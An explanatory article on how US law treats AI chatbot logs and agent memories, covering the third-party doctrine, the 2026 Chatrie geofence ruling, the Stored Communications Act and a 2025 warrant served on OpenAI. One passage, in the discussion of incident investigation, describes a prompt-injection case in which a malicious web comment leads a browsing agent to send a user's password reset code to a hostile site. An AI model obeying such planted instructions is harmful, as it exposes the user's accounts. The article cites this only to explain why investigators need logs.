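# The legal privacy of AI agent memories and logs, and what it means for safety monitoring

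## What AI providers keep, and the legal rules that apply to it

AI agents are programs that use language models to carry out tasks for a user, such as answering email, filling in forms or buying tickets. The companies that run them, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), keep records of this work. A log is the provider's record of the prompts, outputs, tool calls, files read, times and account data from a session. Agent memory is information the system keeps about a user and reuses in later sessions.

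The legal privacy of these records involves three questions: what the government may take, what the provider may read, and what records exist in the first place. A rule that settles one often leaves the other two open. In the United States, the main constitutional rule is the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches and seizures. Lawyers have argued for fifty years over whether it protects information a person has given to a company, and courts are only beginning to apply it to chatbots. The answer also matters for safety, because the logs that expose a user's private life are the same ones that providers check for misuse and investigators use to work out why an agent did harm.

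### The records of one agent session

A hypothetical user, Nora, asks ChatGPT to sort her inbox and book a trip to a clinic in another city. She has connected her Gmail account and left memory on. The agent reads several weeks of mail, including a confirmation from the clinic and a message from her sister about the diagnosis. It then opens a travel site, picks a train and asks Nora to approve the booking. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes such an agent, which works in its own browser on a remote computer, stays signed in to websites between tasks, and asks for confirmation before a booking or payment.

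| Record | In Nora's session | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Her request about the inbox and the trip | Nora; authorized provider staff and contractors; on some work accounts, the employer's administrators |
| Output | The agent's replies and the proposed booking | The same people |
| Tool calls | Requests to Gmail; steps on the travel site | Provider staff; Google and the travel site, for what reaches them; some administrators; Nora, in part |
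| Emails from other people | The messages from the clinic and the sister | Nora and provider staff, but not the senders |
| Memory entry | "Goes to the clinic by morning train," written by the agent | Nora, if the entry is visible to her; provider staff; sometimes a connected app |
| IP address and times | The network address of her device, and when she used it | Provider staff; connected apps may receive the address |
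| Safety classifier's score | An automated rating of whether the session broke the provider's rules | The provider's safety staff |

Most of these records fall under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which defines "content" to include prompts, uploaded files and data from connected services. OpenAI gave more detail about staff access on its help page for *ChatGPT agent*, a product it has since replaced. Authorized employees and outside contractors could open a session to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, handle a legal matter or, unless the user had opted out, improve the models. OpenAI also stored screenshots of the agent's browser with the chat and could take up to 90 days to erase them after the user deleted the chat.

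If Nora's employer provided her account, more people could see her records. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, administrators of some Enterprise accounts can obtain conversation records and app records, which may include the request sent to Gmail and information about the response. Administrators on the smaller Business plan do not automatically get access to private conversations. A connected app may also receive relevant parts of the conversation, existing memories, the user's IP address and an approximate location.

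The sister's email is a harder case because she never dealt with OpenAI. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* explains that app data used in a conversation stays with that conversation until the user deletes it. Disconnecting Gmail stops future access but doesn't erase anything. Her message about someone's diagnosis is therefore in OpenAI's records, and she has no account setting that would let her remove it.

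Memory creates another copy of some of what a user shares, and ChatGPT can save these details without being asked. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists Gmail as a possible source, although OpenAI notes elsewhere that some sources and workflows block new memories. The memory summary shown to users may not include everything ChatGPT can draw on. Deleting a chat does not delete a memory saved from it, so Nora would have to delete both, and OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

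How long the provider keeps the rest depends on what Nora does and what the classifier finds. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps an ordinary chat on a personal account until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days unless security or legal obligations require longer. Flagged material can last much longer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that when its automated systems flag a consumer's chat as a violation, the company keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A score can therefore remain for about five years after the chat is deleted, and anyone who finds it then will know that the system flagged the user but will be unable to check whether the flag was right.

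### How a court applies the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable government searches and seizures of a person's body, home, papers or belongings. A court hearing a challenge under it normally first asks whether a search took place. As the Congressional Research Service explained in *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the government conducts a search when it physically intrudes on a protected area to get information, or when it violates an expectation of privacy that the person actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable. If neither happened, the inquiry ends and the police needed no warrant, however intimate the information.

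If there was a search, the court asks whether the police had a warrant or an exception applied. A warrant is a judge's order allowing a described search. It requires probable cause, which is roughly a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Consent is a common exception. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism case in which the police reported that the suspect gave them his passcode and agreed to a search of his phone, where they found his questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

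The court only then considers whether to suppress the evidence, which means keeping it out of the trial because it was obtained unlawfully. Even if the search was unlawful, the court may admit the evidence under the Supreme Court's good-faith exception (*United States v. Leon*, 1984) if the officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later turned out to be invalid. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about location records held by Google, the trial judge found the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the evidence anyway. The Supreme Court later found that there had been a search and left the other questions to the lower court.

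Investigators often prefer a subpoena to a warrant because it is much easier to get. A subpoena is a demand for evidence that usually doesn't need a judge's prior approval. The evidence only has to be relevant, though the demand must also fall within the agency's legal authority and not be too vague or broad. The recipient can refuse and make the government go to court to enforce the subpoena, whereas a warrant lets officers seize the evidence directly. The police could subpoena Nora's October sessions because they might be relevant to an inquiry, but to get a warrant they would have to persuade a judge that the sessions probably contained evidence of a crime.

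### The third-party doctrine

Courts have traditionally held that the government does not conduct a search when it obtains a person's records from a company. Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment does not protect information that a person voluntarily gives to a company or another person. The modern rule rests mainly on two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s.

In the earlier case, *United States v. Miller* (1976), a fire broke out in January 1973 in a Georgia warehouse that Mitch Miller rented, and firemen and sheriff's officials found a distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey inside. Two weeks later, federal agents served subpoenas on the presidents of Miller's two banks. A court clerk had issued the forms blank, and the prosecutor's office had filled them in. The banks handed over copies of checks, deposit slips and statements without telling Miller, and prosecutors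 used the checks at his trial.

The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records. The majority reasoned that they were the banks' business records of transactions to which the banks were parties, and that Miller neither owned nor possessed them. It added that a depositor "takes the risk, in revealing his affairs to another," that the other person will pass the information to the government, even if the depositor expected the bank to use it only for a limited purpose and keep it confidential. The majority reached this conclusion even though a federal statute required the banks to keep the records.

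Three years later, *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended the reasoning from bank records to telephone equipment. A man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then made threatening calls to her. The police suspected Michael Lee Smith and, without a warrant, asked the telephone company to install a pen register, which records the numbers dialed from a line but not the conversation. It recorded a call from Smith's home to McDonough, and the police used that record to get a warrant to search his house.

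The majority, five justices to three, doubted that callers expect the numbers they dial to stay secret, since they see long-distance calls listed on their bills. It also held that any such expectation would be unreasonable, because Smith had "assumed the risk" that the company would tell the police. Smith argued that automatic equipment, unlike a human operator, records only what the company programs it to record, and that the company did not usually record local calls. The Court rejected this argument. It held that the switching equipment was "merely the modern counterpart of the operator," and that the company's usual practice did not matter because it had been free to record the number.

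A broad reading of these decisions would cover almost everything people do online, because nearly every online service works by passing information to a company. The Congressional Research Service makes this point about digital data in general, and it applies to Nora's session because she typed the prompt into OpenAI's service and gave the agent access to her mail. Under the reasoning in *Smith*, it would not help her that no human at OpenAI read the session or that the company deleted such sessions quickly.

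The *Smith* majority argued that callers could not expect secrecy, pointing out that telephone companies used pen registers to detect fraud and that phone books told customers the company could help the authorities trace obscene calls. Today's equivalent would be OpenAI's statement in its privacy policy that it monitors content to prevent misuse. If a court followed this reasoning closely, warning users about monitoring would weaken their constitutional protection.

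Justice Thurgood Marshall raised this problem in dissent. If notice of a risk were enough to remove protection, he wrote, the government could remove it from first-class mail by announcing that it would read random samples. The majority conceded in a footnote that courts would need a different test in some such cases, but did not say which. Marshall also objected that people can only assume a risk if they have some choice about it, and that for many people the telephone was a necessity. Justice William Brennan had made a similar argument in *Miller*, quoting a California court's remark that bank records amount to a "virtual current biography."

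*Smith* and *Miller* fit some of Nora's records better than others. Her IP address closely resembles a dialed number, but her prompt differs from both a dialed number and a check. The *Smith* majority stressed that a pen register captures no contents, and the *Miller* majority stressed that checks "are not confidential communications." The government could answer that Nora addressed her prompt to OpenAI's own system, which makes OpenAI a party to the exchange, much as the banks were parties to the checks, whereas a telephone company only carries a caller's words to someone else. That argument is weaker for her sister's email, which was never addressed to OpenAI.

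In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find no federal ruling on whether users keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. The digital-rights group EFF, by contrast, maintains that the matter is already settled and that chat logs require a warrant just as emails do. The Supreme Court has twice refused to apply the third-party doctrine to cell phone location records, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and again in *Chatrie*.

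### Limits on the government and limits on the provider

All of these cases are about what the government may do. As the Supreme Court repeated in *Chatrie*, the Fourth Amendment guards against arbitrary invasions "by governmental officials," and OpenAI's employees are not governmental officials. Under the government-agent rule, a private company's search counts as the government's only when the government required or directed it. In *Smith*, for example, the telephone company installed the pen register because the police asked, and the justices assumed that this made it state action.

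If the Supreme Court gave chat logs full protection, the police would need a warrant for Nora's session, but OpenAI could still run its classifier on all of it, and its staff could still open it to investigate abuse. Limits on the provider have to come from elsewhere, such as its contract with the user, a privacy statute, or encryption that prevents the company from reading the logs. In its policy, OpenAI also reserves the right to share data with the authorities when it decides, in its "sole discretion," that someone has broken its terms or the law. The main federal check on such disclosures is the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute on when providers may or must hand over stored communications and customer records.

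Privacy rules can affect three uses of the logs. The first is misuse monitoring, the provider's automated and human review of use to find crimes or violations of its rules. OpenAI has written that some serious risks may become visible only across multiple interactions, so this monitoring may need records from more than one exchange. The second is incident investigation, which reconstructs what an AI system did and why after harm or a near miss. OpenAI warned on its help page that an agent looking for a restaurant could read a malicious comment on a web page and follow its instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a hostile site. If that happened while Nora's agent was looking at trains, she might see only a successful booking in her own view of the session. An investigator would need the text of the page, the tool calls and the times.

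Government access is the third use, and the only one that a warrant requirement directly restricts. Deletion affects all three. If OpenAI erased Nora's session after an hour, neither police with a valid warrant nor the engineer trying to learn how the code got out would find it the next day.

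## Chatrie v. United States: location records held by Google

The Supreme Court first limited the third-party doctrine for digital records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police suspected Timothy Carpenter in a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores. Without a warrant, they ordered a wireless carrier to hand over seven days of his cell-site location information, the record a carrier makes each time a phone connects to one of its antennas. The records placed Carpenter at the scene of a robbery as it happened, and he asked the trial court to exclude them.

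The government argued that Carpenter had given this information to his carrier, much as Mitch Miller had given his checks to his banks. The majority disagreed for two reasons, which became tests for later cases. The first test is how revealing the data is. A phone goes almost everywhere its owner goes, including homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, and the police could use the carrier's records to reconstruct anyone's past movements with little effort. The second test is whether the person chose to share the data. Phones produce these records automatically, and people can hardly take part in modern life without a phone, so the majority did not think Carpenter had chosen to expose his movements. The Court left open whether the police could obtain less than a week of records without a warrant, and eight years later, in *Chatrie*, it had to decide a case about two hours of records.

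### The robbery and the geofence warrant

On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. He handed a teller a note demanding $100,000, then brandished a gun, forced the manager to open a safe and left on foot with $195,000. From witnesses and security cameras, the police learned only that he had approached from the corner of a church next door and seemed to be talking on a cell phone.

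The police asked a magistrate for a geofence warrant, which makes a company identify the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. It is a type of reverse warrant, meaning one that starts from a place, search term or prompt and asks the company which users match it. They directed the warrant to Google, which then stored a record called Location History for more than 500 million users. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It had worked out a standard procedure with law enforcement, and the Midlothian police followed it:

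1. Google gave the police anonymized data for 19 devices that had been within 150 meters of the credit union between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m.
2. The police chose nine of the devices, and Google supplied their locations from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., both inside and outside the circle.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google supplied the users' names and contact details.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after it. The other two apparently had nothing to do with the crime, according to law professor Christy Lopez (2026, *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*).

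The warrant gave the police almost no criteria for choosing devices at the later steps. They first asked for more data on all 19 devices, and they shortened the list to nine only because Google insisted. The data for three of those nine showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

Chatrie asked the trial judge to suppress the evidence, but the judge refused under the good-faith exception. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court, then ruled that there had been no search because he had voluntarily exposed only two hours of data. The full court reheard the case and split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

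### Why the majority found a search

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason. Kagan argued that everything the Court had relied on in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to Location History.

| | Cell-site records in *Carpenter* | Location History in *Chatrie* |
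|---|---|---|
| Period at issue | Seven days | Two hours |
| Accuracy | An area of one-eighth to four square miles | About 20 meters |
| Readings per day | 101 on average | About 720, or one every two minutes |
| Height above ground | Not available | An estimate good enough to show the floor of a building |
| Starting point for the police | A known suspect | A place |
| Who uses the records | The carrier, for purposes such as finding weak spots in its network | Google, and the user, as a record of past trips |

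With Location History, the police could pick a place, such as a crime scene, a protest march or a private home, and find out who had been there. This made the records more powerful than those in *Carpenter*, where the police needed a name before they could request records.

Kagan also thought that Location History belonged more to the user than cell-site records did. Most people don't know that cell-site records exist and would never try to retrieve them, but Google's users looked up their Location History to remember a restaurant or see how far they had walked, and they could edit it. In the part of the opinion that matters most for AI conversations, Kagan called Location History a "personal journal" and compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

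The government mainly argued that two hours of data reveals too little to count as a search. It pointed out that a single stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went. It also relied on *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which the Court allowed police to follow a car for hours using a radio beeper. Kagan answered that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defense lawyer, and that police with access to a complete database can choose the two hours they want. She considered *Knotts* different because it concerned a crude device and travel on public roads.

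Kagan also reasoned more broadly that constitutional protection does not require the police to have collected a minimum amount of information. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the case behind the reasonable-expectation test, the police had recorded just 18 minutes of telephone calls. The government conceded that tracking someone into a home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan rejected this distinction because officers can't know in advance what they will find, so whether they conducted a search cannot depend on it.

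The government also argued that Chatrie had volunteered his data. It said that carrying a phone may be unavoidable, but only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on Location History. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. She added that Google did not explain in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location.

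Kagan also saw no workable way to tie the rule to a feature's popularity. At the hearing, the government said the case would be "much closer" if 80 percent of account holders had used Location History. She noted that nearly everything on a smartphone requires some choice by the user, including sending an email in Gmail or adding an appointment to Google Calendar. If that choice were enough to remove protection, emails and calendars would lose it too. She concluded that people do not share private information with a company, in the legally relevant sense, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

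### Gorsuch's property argument and the dissents

Gorsuch would abandon the reasonable-expectation test. He argued that it has no basis in the text of the Fourth Amendment and that nobody knows whether judges should ask what privacy people expect or what they ought to expect. He would instead ask whether the government searched a person's "papers" or "effects," and he found evidence that "effects" meant almost any personal property in the eighteenth century.

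In Gorsuch's view, Location History met that definition because Chatrie could view, edit, export and delete the records. In its terms, Google also called them "your" information and promised to protect them from unauthorized access, which Gorsuch treated as a right to exclude others. State law supported his view too, since Virginia and many other states classify computer data as property. Google's ability to use the data did not change this, just as a driver who gives a valet the keys still owns the car.

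Gorsuch's approach could protect many kinds of records stored online, but it relies on contract terms that the provider writes. A company that gave users fewer rights to edit or delete their data might leave them with a weaker constitutional claim.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined on this point only by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought the Court should not have decided the case. The officers had relied on a warrant, so Chatrie would almost certainly lose under the good-faith exception whatever the Court said about searches. Google had also changed how it stored Location History, which made this kind of warrant obsolete.

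On the merits, Alito argued that *Miller* settled the case, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his dissent. He reasoned that Google, like the banks in *Miller*, was a party to a business relationship and used the information for its own purposes, including advertising. Google also told users that it might share their location with law enforcement. Alito denied that Chatrie had any property right at stake. Even if Chatrie owned the files, Alito argued, the police had received only a spreadsheet of facts that Google compiled from them, and nobody can own a fact such as his presence at a credit union at a certain time.

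Alito's strongest criticism was about how far the new rule would extend. Bank and card records can show a person's donations, doctors and choice of bars, yet the Constitution still doesn't require the police to get a warrant for them. He asked whether they would now need one for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. In his view, all of these "fall squarely within the third-party doctrine." He thought the majority's holding about location did not formally change that, but he expected the holding to spread beyond location. In a short separate dissent, Barrett accepted *Carpenter* and the Court's decision to hear the case, but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

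### Orin Kerr's locker test

In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), which supported the government, the Stanford law professor Orin Kerr proposed a different test, in which courts ask whether the police have done the modern equivalent of breaking into a protected space. Someone who rents a storage locker has Fourth Amendment rights in its contents, even though a company owns the locker. Kerr thinks people have the same rights in their emails and Dropbox files, which he describes as being in a "virtual private locker."

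This approach depends on the user's control over the records. Chatrie could delete entries from his Location History, but as far as Kerr could tell from the limited evidence, he could not edit an entry or store anything else there. Google's network created the records. Kerr therefore concluded that they were probably not in a locker.

Kerr also rejected the argument from *Carpenter*. He reads that decision as protecting people from having to accept constant surveillance in order to take part in modern society. Location History is optional, so in his view it does not force anyone to do that. He also doubted that Location History had given the police much new power. A former Google official who helped design the company's geofence policy told him that the warrants were little more than "investigative lottery tickets."

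However, Kerr opposed the government's argument based on the two-hour period. He pointed out that if the threshold were a week of records, the police could ask for six days and 23 hours and then ask again. The majority agreed with him on this point, although it ruled against the side he supported.

After the Court heard the case in April, Kerr (2026) wrote in *A Few Thoughts on the Chatrie Oral Argument* that it had been "a good morning for the government," but the Court ruled against it. In a comment published by Stanford Law School, *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he called the opinion "surprising" and said people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home.

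### Applying the reasoning to AI conversations

Nora's clinic session has a better claim to protection than Chatrie's location records in several ways. Her session contains the reason for her visit, because the agent read her sister's message about the diagnosis, while the government could say that a stop at a doctor's office does not reveal the reason. Nora also wrote her own prompts and can reopen the conversation to check what she booked, whereas Google's software logged Chatrie's movements in the background. Her conversation is at least as much like a personal journal as a map of old trips is. If courts protect such conversations, the rejection of a grace period means the police would need a warrant even to get one.

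Kagan's comparison with emails and documents also helps Nora, because her session includes copies of emails. It would be strange if the police needed a warrant to get the clinic's message from Google but only a subpoena to get the same message from OpenAI. EFF treats chat logs and emails alike. The law firm WilmerHale, which wrote a brief in the case supporting neither side, is more cautious. In *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the firm predicts that courts will be more likely to protect material the more a user treats it as his own, or the more it reveals about his activities.

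The ruling also weakens the argument that users lose their privacy when a provider monitors them. In *Smith*, the majority counted the telephone company's own use of pen registers against the caller. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that Google used Location History for its own purposes and still found a reasonable expectation of privacy. By that reasoning, OpenAI could run a misuse classifier over Nora's session without giving the police free access to it.

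The effect of a provider's terms of service is less settled. Alito counted Google's warning about law enforcement against Chatrie, while Gorsuch counted the company's promises in Chatrie's favor. Kerr would ignore both, because he thinks a private contract can neither create nor remove Fourth Amendment rights. On his view, users would keep their constitutional protection however openly a provider described its safety monitoring. The majority did not adopt a general rule, although Kagan mentioned what Google's prompt had failed to tell users.

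Nora's biggest obstacle is that the Court ruled only on location records. The legal publisher Best Lawyers argues that the principle behind *Chatrie* applies directly to prompts but warns lawyers that the decision does not by itself protect a chat log. Both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* relied on an old expectation that the police could not follow everybody all the time. A chat log usually says little about a person's movements, so a court would need another reason to think that technology had given the police a new power. A defendant could argue that no company used to hold transcripts of millions of people's medical and legal worries. The government could reply that people have always been free to write to a business about their worries and took the same risk as Miller when they did.

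*Miller* remains good law. The majority distinguished it by saying that checks and deposit slips contain "limited types of personal information." That description is not very convincing for modern card records, as Alito pointed out, but the distinction is more helpful to chat users, because a log that can contain a diagnosis, a family quarrel and a draft letter to a lawyer is hard to describe as limited.

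Another difficulty is that chatbot users want the provider's system to read what they write. Kagan reasoned that people had not shared their Location History in the usual sense, which implies wanting "a third party to see or use it." Nora wants OpenAI's system to use her prompt, since otherwise it could not answer. But many people who turned on Location History also wanted Google's system to use their data, because it gave them commute updates and recommendations. Kagan treated Google's access as simply what happens when someone uses a service on a phone. To be consistent, courts would probably have to treat automated processing for the user's benefit as something less than sharing. The Court did not say this explicitly, and in *Smith* it had refused to treat a machine differently from a human operator.

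An agent complicates the point further because it passes information on. Nora wants the train company to receive her travel dates, and the company is a party to the booking, much as Miller's banks were parties to his transactions. A court could require a warrant for her conversation with the agent and still let the police subpoena the booking record from the train company.

Under Kerr's locker test, Nora would have a stronger claim to protection for her prompts than Chatrie would for his location records, because she decided what to write. Her claim is less certain for the agent's replies because the system generated them, much as Google's network generated the location entries. A court might also decide that a chatbot is not a locker. Kerr distinguishes storing something with a company from sending something to it, and a prompt involves both, since OpenAI receives it as a message and then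 keeps it for Nora in her chat history.

It is also unclear how much the ruling depends on the use of a phone. Kagan wrote repeatedly about what people do on cell phones, and Gorsuch asked whether she meant to give the third-party doctrine a "quiet burial" for anything shared through smartphone apps. If Nora used a laptop instead, the same prompt would reach the same server and reveal the same things. There is little reason to treat it differently, but the majority did not discuss that situation.

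The majority opinion is probably best read as requiring the police to get a warrant for prompts, since prompts resemble the emails and documents that Kagan used as examples. But Kerr argued that Google's disclosure of the three names was not a search, even if the earlier steps were, because the law does not protect basic account information. The law firm Perkins Coie, reporting on a panel at a 2026 privacy conference, describes the protection of chatbot conversations as an open question, although the panelists argued that the police should generally need a warrant.

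### The open questions about reverse warrants

The Supreme Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the police had probable cause at each step and whether the Midlothian warrant described the search precisely enough. The majority said the police may still act without a warrant in an emergency. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would also have held the last two steps unconstitutional, because the officers chose whom to investigate more closely without returning to a magistrate.

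The Fourth Circuit had not yet ruled when Lopez wrote about the case in August 2026. She expected Chatrie's conviction to stand under the good-faith exception, as Carpenter's had, even if he won the argument about the warrant. On June 30, the day after *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court also set aside two other geofence decisions, from a Texas court and the Eleventh Circuit, and told those courts to reconsider them (Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026)).

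If courts allow reverse warrants, the police could ask OpenAI to search its logs and name everyone who had asked about a certain poison or address. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* (2026) calls AI records natural targets for this technique. A ruling that prompts are private would not settle such a case, because the police would have a warrant and the dispute would be about whether a warrant can authorize a search of everyone's logs.

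Chatrie argued that a warrant cannot authorize a geofence search, because Google had to check the records of millions of people to find 19 devices. The Fifth Circuit had taken a similar view in 2024. Kerr disagrees, arguing that a computer checking for matches reveals nothing about the people who don't match, so only the people whose records are reported to the police have been searched. He would allow a geofence warrant if it set narrow limits on time and area. A search for a prompt can't be limited by area, so a court that followed Kerr would need another limit, such as very specific wording and a short period.

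Lopez doubts that judges will be strict about this. They usually consider a search after it has produced evidence against the defendant, and they don't weigh the privacy of the other people whose data the police examined. She notes that Google objected to 3,000 judge-signed geofence warrants as too broad, and that the police did not follow up on 2,500 of them. She adds that the police can sometimes buy location data from commercial sellers. A Senate bill would stop them from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

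### Lower-court decisions since Chatrie

Most of the reported disputes over extending *Chatrie* have involved license plate readers, the roadside cameras that record passing cars. In September 2026, a federal district court found that using the company Flock's network of these cameras was not a search (Reason, *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"*, 2026). On October 1, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma reached a different conclusion in a drug case. A deputy had looked up a car because of its California plate and received a month of data showing more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill cited *Chatrie* repeatedly and excluded the evidence (Smalley, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, 2026).

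Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, saw Hill's ruling and several state cases as signs that warrantless use of the cameras is unconstitutional. Later in November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama was not persuaded by Hill's reasoning and admitted similar evidence. He relied on the older rule that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, described the two decisions as part of a wider disagreement.

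These cases are little help in deciding whether chat logs are private, whichever side is right. They concern location, and drivers don't give Flock their plate numbers in order to use its service. The judges therefore had to decide how revealing the data was, but not whether someone who willingly types information into an app has shared it.

Search records are a closer comparison, and courts are divided on them. In December 2025, in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary, unprotected Google searches (Data Privacy + Security Insider). The police had used a reverse warrant to find out who had searched for a particular term. Colorado's highest court was more protective in 2023, finding that police interfered with a man's possessory interest in his search history when they copied it. Gorsuch cited the Colorado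 decision to support his property argument.

*Kurtz* was decided six months before *Chatrie*, and a defendant in Pennsylvania could now argue that *Kurtz* conflicts with the Supreme Court's reasoning about ordinary phone use. Prosecutors could answer with Alito's statement that search histories still fall under the third-party doctrine. As of early December 2026, no court was publicly known to have applied *Chatrie* to search queries or chatbot prompts.

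## The 2025 Maine warrant for a ChatGPT user's identity

In September 2025, nine months before *Chatrie*, a federal court in Maine issued a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts he had typed. The prompts investigators relied on were unrelated to any crime.

Homeland Security Investigations, a unit of the immigration agency ICE, had been looking since 2019 for a person suspected of running or moderating at least 15 dark-web forums, according to heise's *Precedent*. The forums had at least 300,000 users and carried images of child sexual abuse. An undercover agent began talking with the suspect, who was known only by a username. The suspect mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers. In one prompt, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. ChatGPT answered another with a poem in the style of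 Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A."

The agents used these exchanges to single out the user. Many people might ask ChatGPT for a funny poem, but probably only one received that exact poem. The warrant described the user by his prompts and ChatGPT's answers, and dated the Holmes prompt to about April 18, 2025.

Besides the user's name, the warrant covered account credentials, session histories and IP addresses for that April, according to the Congressional Research Service. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* cites press reports that the government also sought the user's other conversations with ChatGPT and any payment data. The agents could therefore use two harmless prompts to get access to private conversations that the suspect had never mentioned to them.

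OpenAI sent back an Excel spreadsheet, but its contents are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it named the right man. According to heise, the investigators did not need it, because the suspect had told the undercover agent that he had lived in Germany for seven years and that his father had served in Afghanistan. These and other details led them to a 36-year-old man who had worked at Ramstein Air Force Base, and prosecutors charged him with conspiracy. The case shows that OpenAI could respond to such a demand, but it is weak evidence that such demands help solve crimes.

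It is also unclear how OpenAI found the account. Pfefferkorn asks how far back the company can search, how much work that takes, and whether it can search free and paid accounts equally well. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, called the Maine warrant the first known federal warrant of its kind, but others may still be under seal.

### What the Stored Communications Act requires

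The agents applied for the warrant under the Stored Communications Act. Congress passed the Act in 1986, ten years after *Miller*, partly because a Senate committee feared that data held by an outside computer operator might have no constitutional protection. To find out what the Act requires of the police, a lawyer has to classify the company's service and then the data.

The Act, which the U.S. Code prints as *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018), covers two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive communications, as an email provider does. A remote computing service offers computer storage or processing to the public. In 1986, a business might have used one to process its payroll on another company's mainframe. One company can provide both kinds of service, as Google does with Gmail, which delivers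 messages and then stores them.

The lawyer then has to separate content from records. Content is the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, such as the body and subject line of an email. Records are information about the communication or the customer, such as an IP address. Section 2703, which the U.S. Code titles *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets the required process based on both answers.

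| Data | Example from Nora's account | What section 2703 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Content in "electronic storage" with a communication service for 180 days or less | A new email waiting in her Gmail inbox | A warrant |
| Older content, or content held by a remote computing service | Possibly, her chat about the clinic | A warrant; or, if the government notifies her, a subpoena or court order |
| Other records about the customer | Detailed records of her account activity | A court order or a warrant |
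| Basic subscriber information | Her name, IP address, session times and means of payment | A subpoena |

The court order in the table is easier to get than a warrant. The government must give a judge specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the data is relevant and material to a criminal investigation, but it does not need probable cause. It can also ask to delay the notice to the customer. Section 2703 covers only stored data. If the police wanted to watch Nora's conversation as it happened, they would need a wiretap order, which is harder to get than an ordinary warrant.

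Privacy lawyers have worried about the second row for years. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado, 2026) points out that some interpretations of the Act let the government obtain content without a warrant if it is more than 180 days old or the user has already opened it. Both exceptions would be very broad for chatbots. Nora reads each answer as it appears, so if opened content is exempt, almost her entire chat history would lose the protection of a warrant immediately.

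### Whether prompts and answers count as content

None of this helps Nora unless the Act covers chatbots. Its drafters were thinking of messages between people. *From Prompt to Production*, a Colorado Bar Association article, says no reported decision has directly settled whether a one-on-one conversation with a chatbot is an "electronic communication."

Pell and Salgado argue that a prompt is the content of a communication even though only a machine receives it. In a passage that Pfefferkorn quotes in her lecture slides, they point out that Congress defined "electronic communication" broadly and did not require that a second person receive it. A user who uploads data for her own use, to store it or have a computer process it, is still making an electronic communication. Congress knew in 1986 that people valued computer services for these purposes.

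Pfefferkorn supports this with the example of web browsing. Visiting a website involves an exchange between a person's browser and a company's computer, and courts have treated such exchanges as electronic communications for more than twenty years. Courts have had more trouble deciding which parts of these exchanges are content, but they have included search queries and information typed into online forms. Pfefferkorn concludes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts clearly count as content. She thinks the model's answers do too, since they also convey the substance of the exchange.

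She also finds some support in the Maine affidavit. It cited the parts of section 2703 on communications and on remote computing, which suggests the government thought the Act applied to OpenAI. But she concedes that the agent may have copied the language from a template for email warrants.

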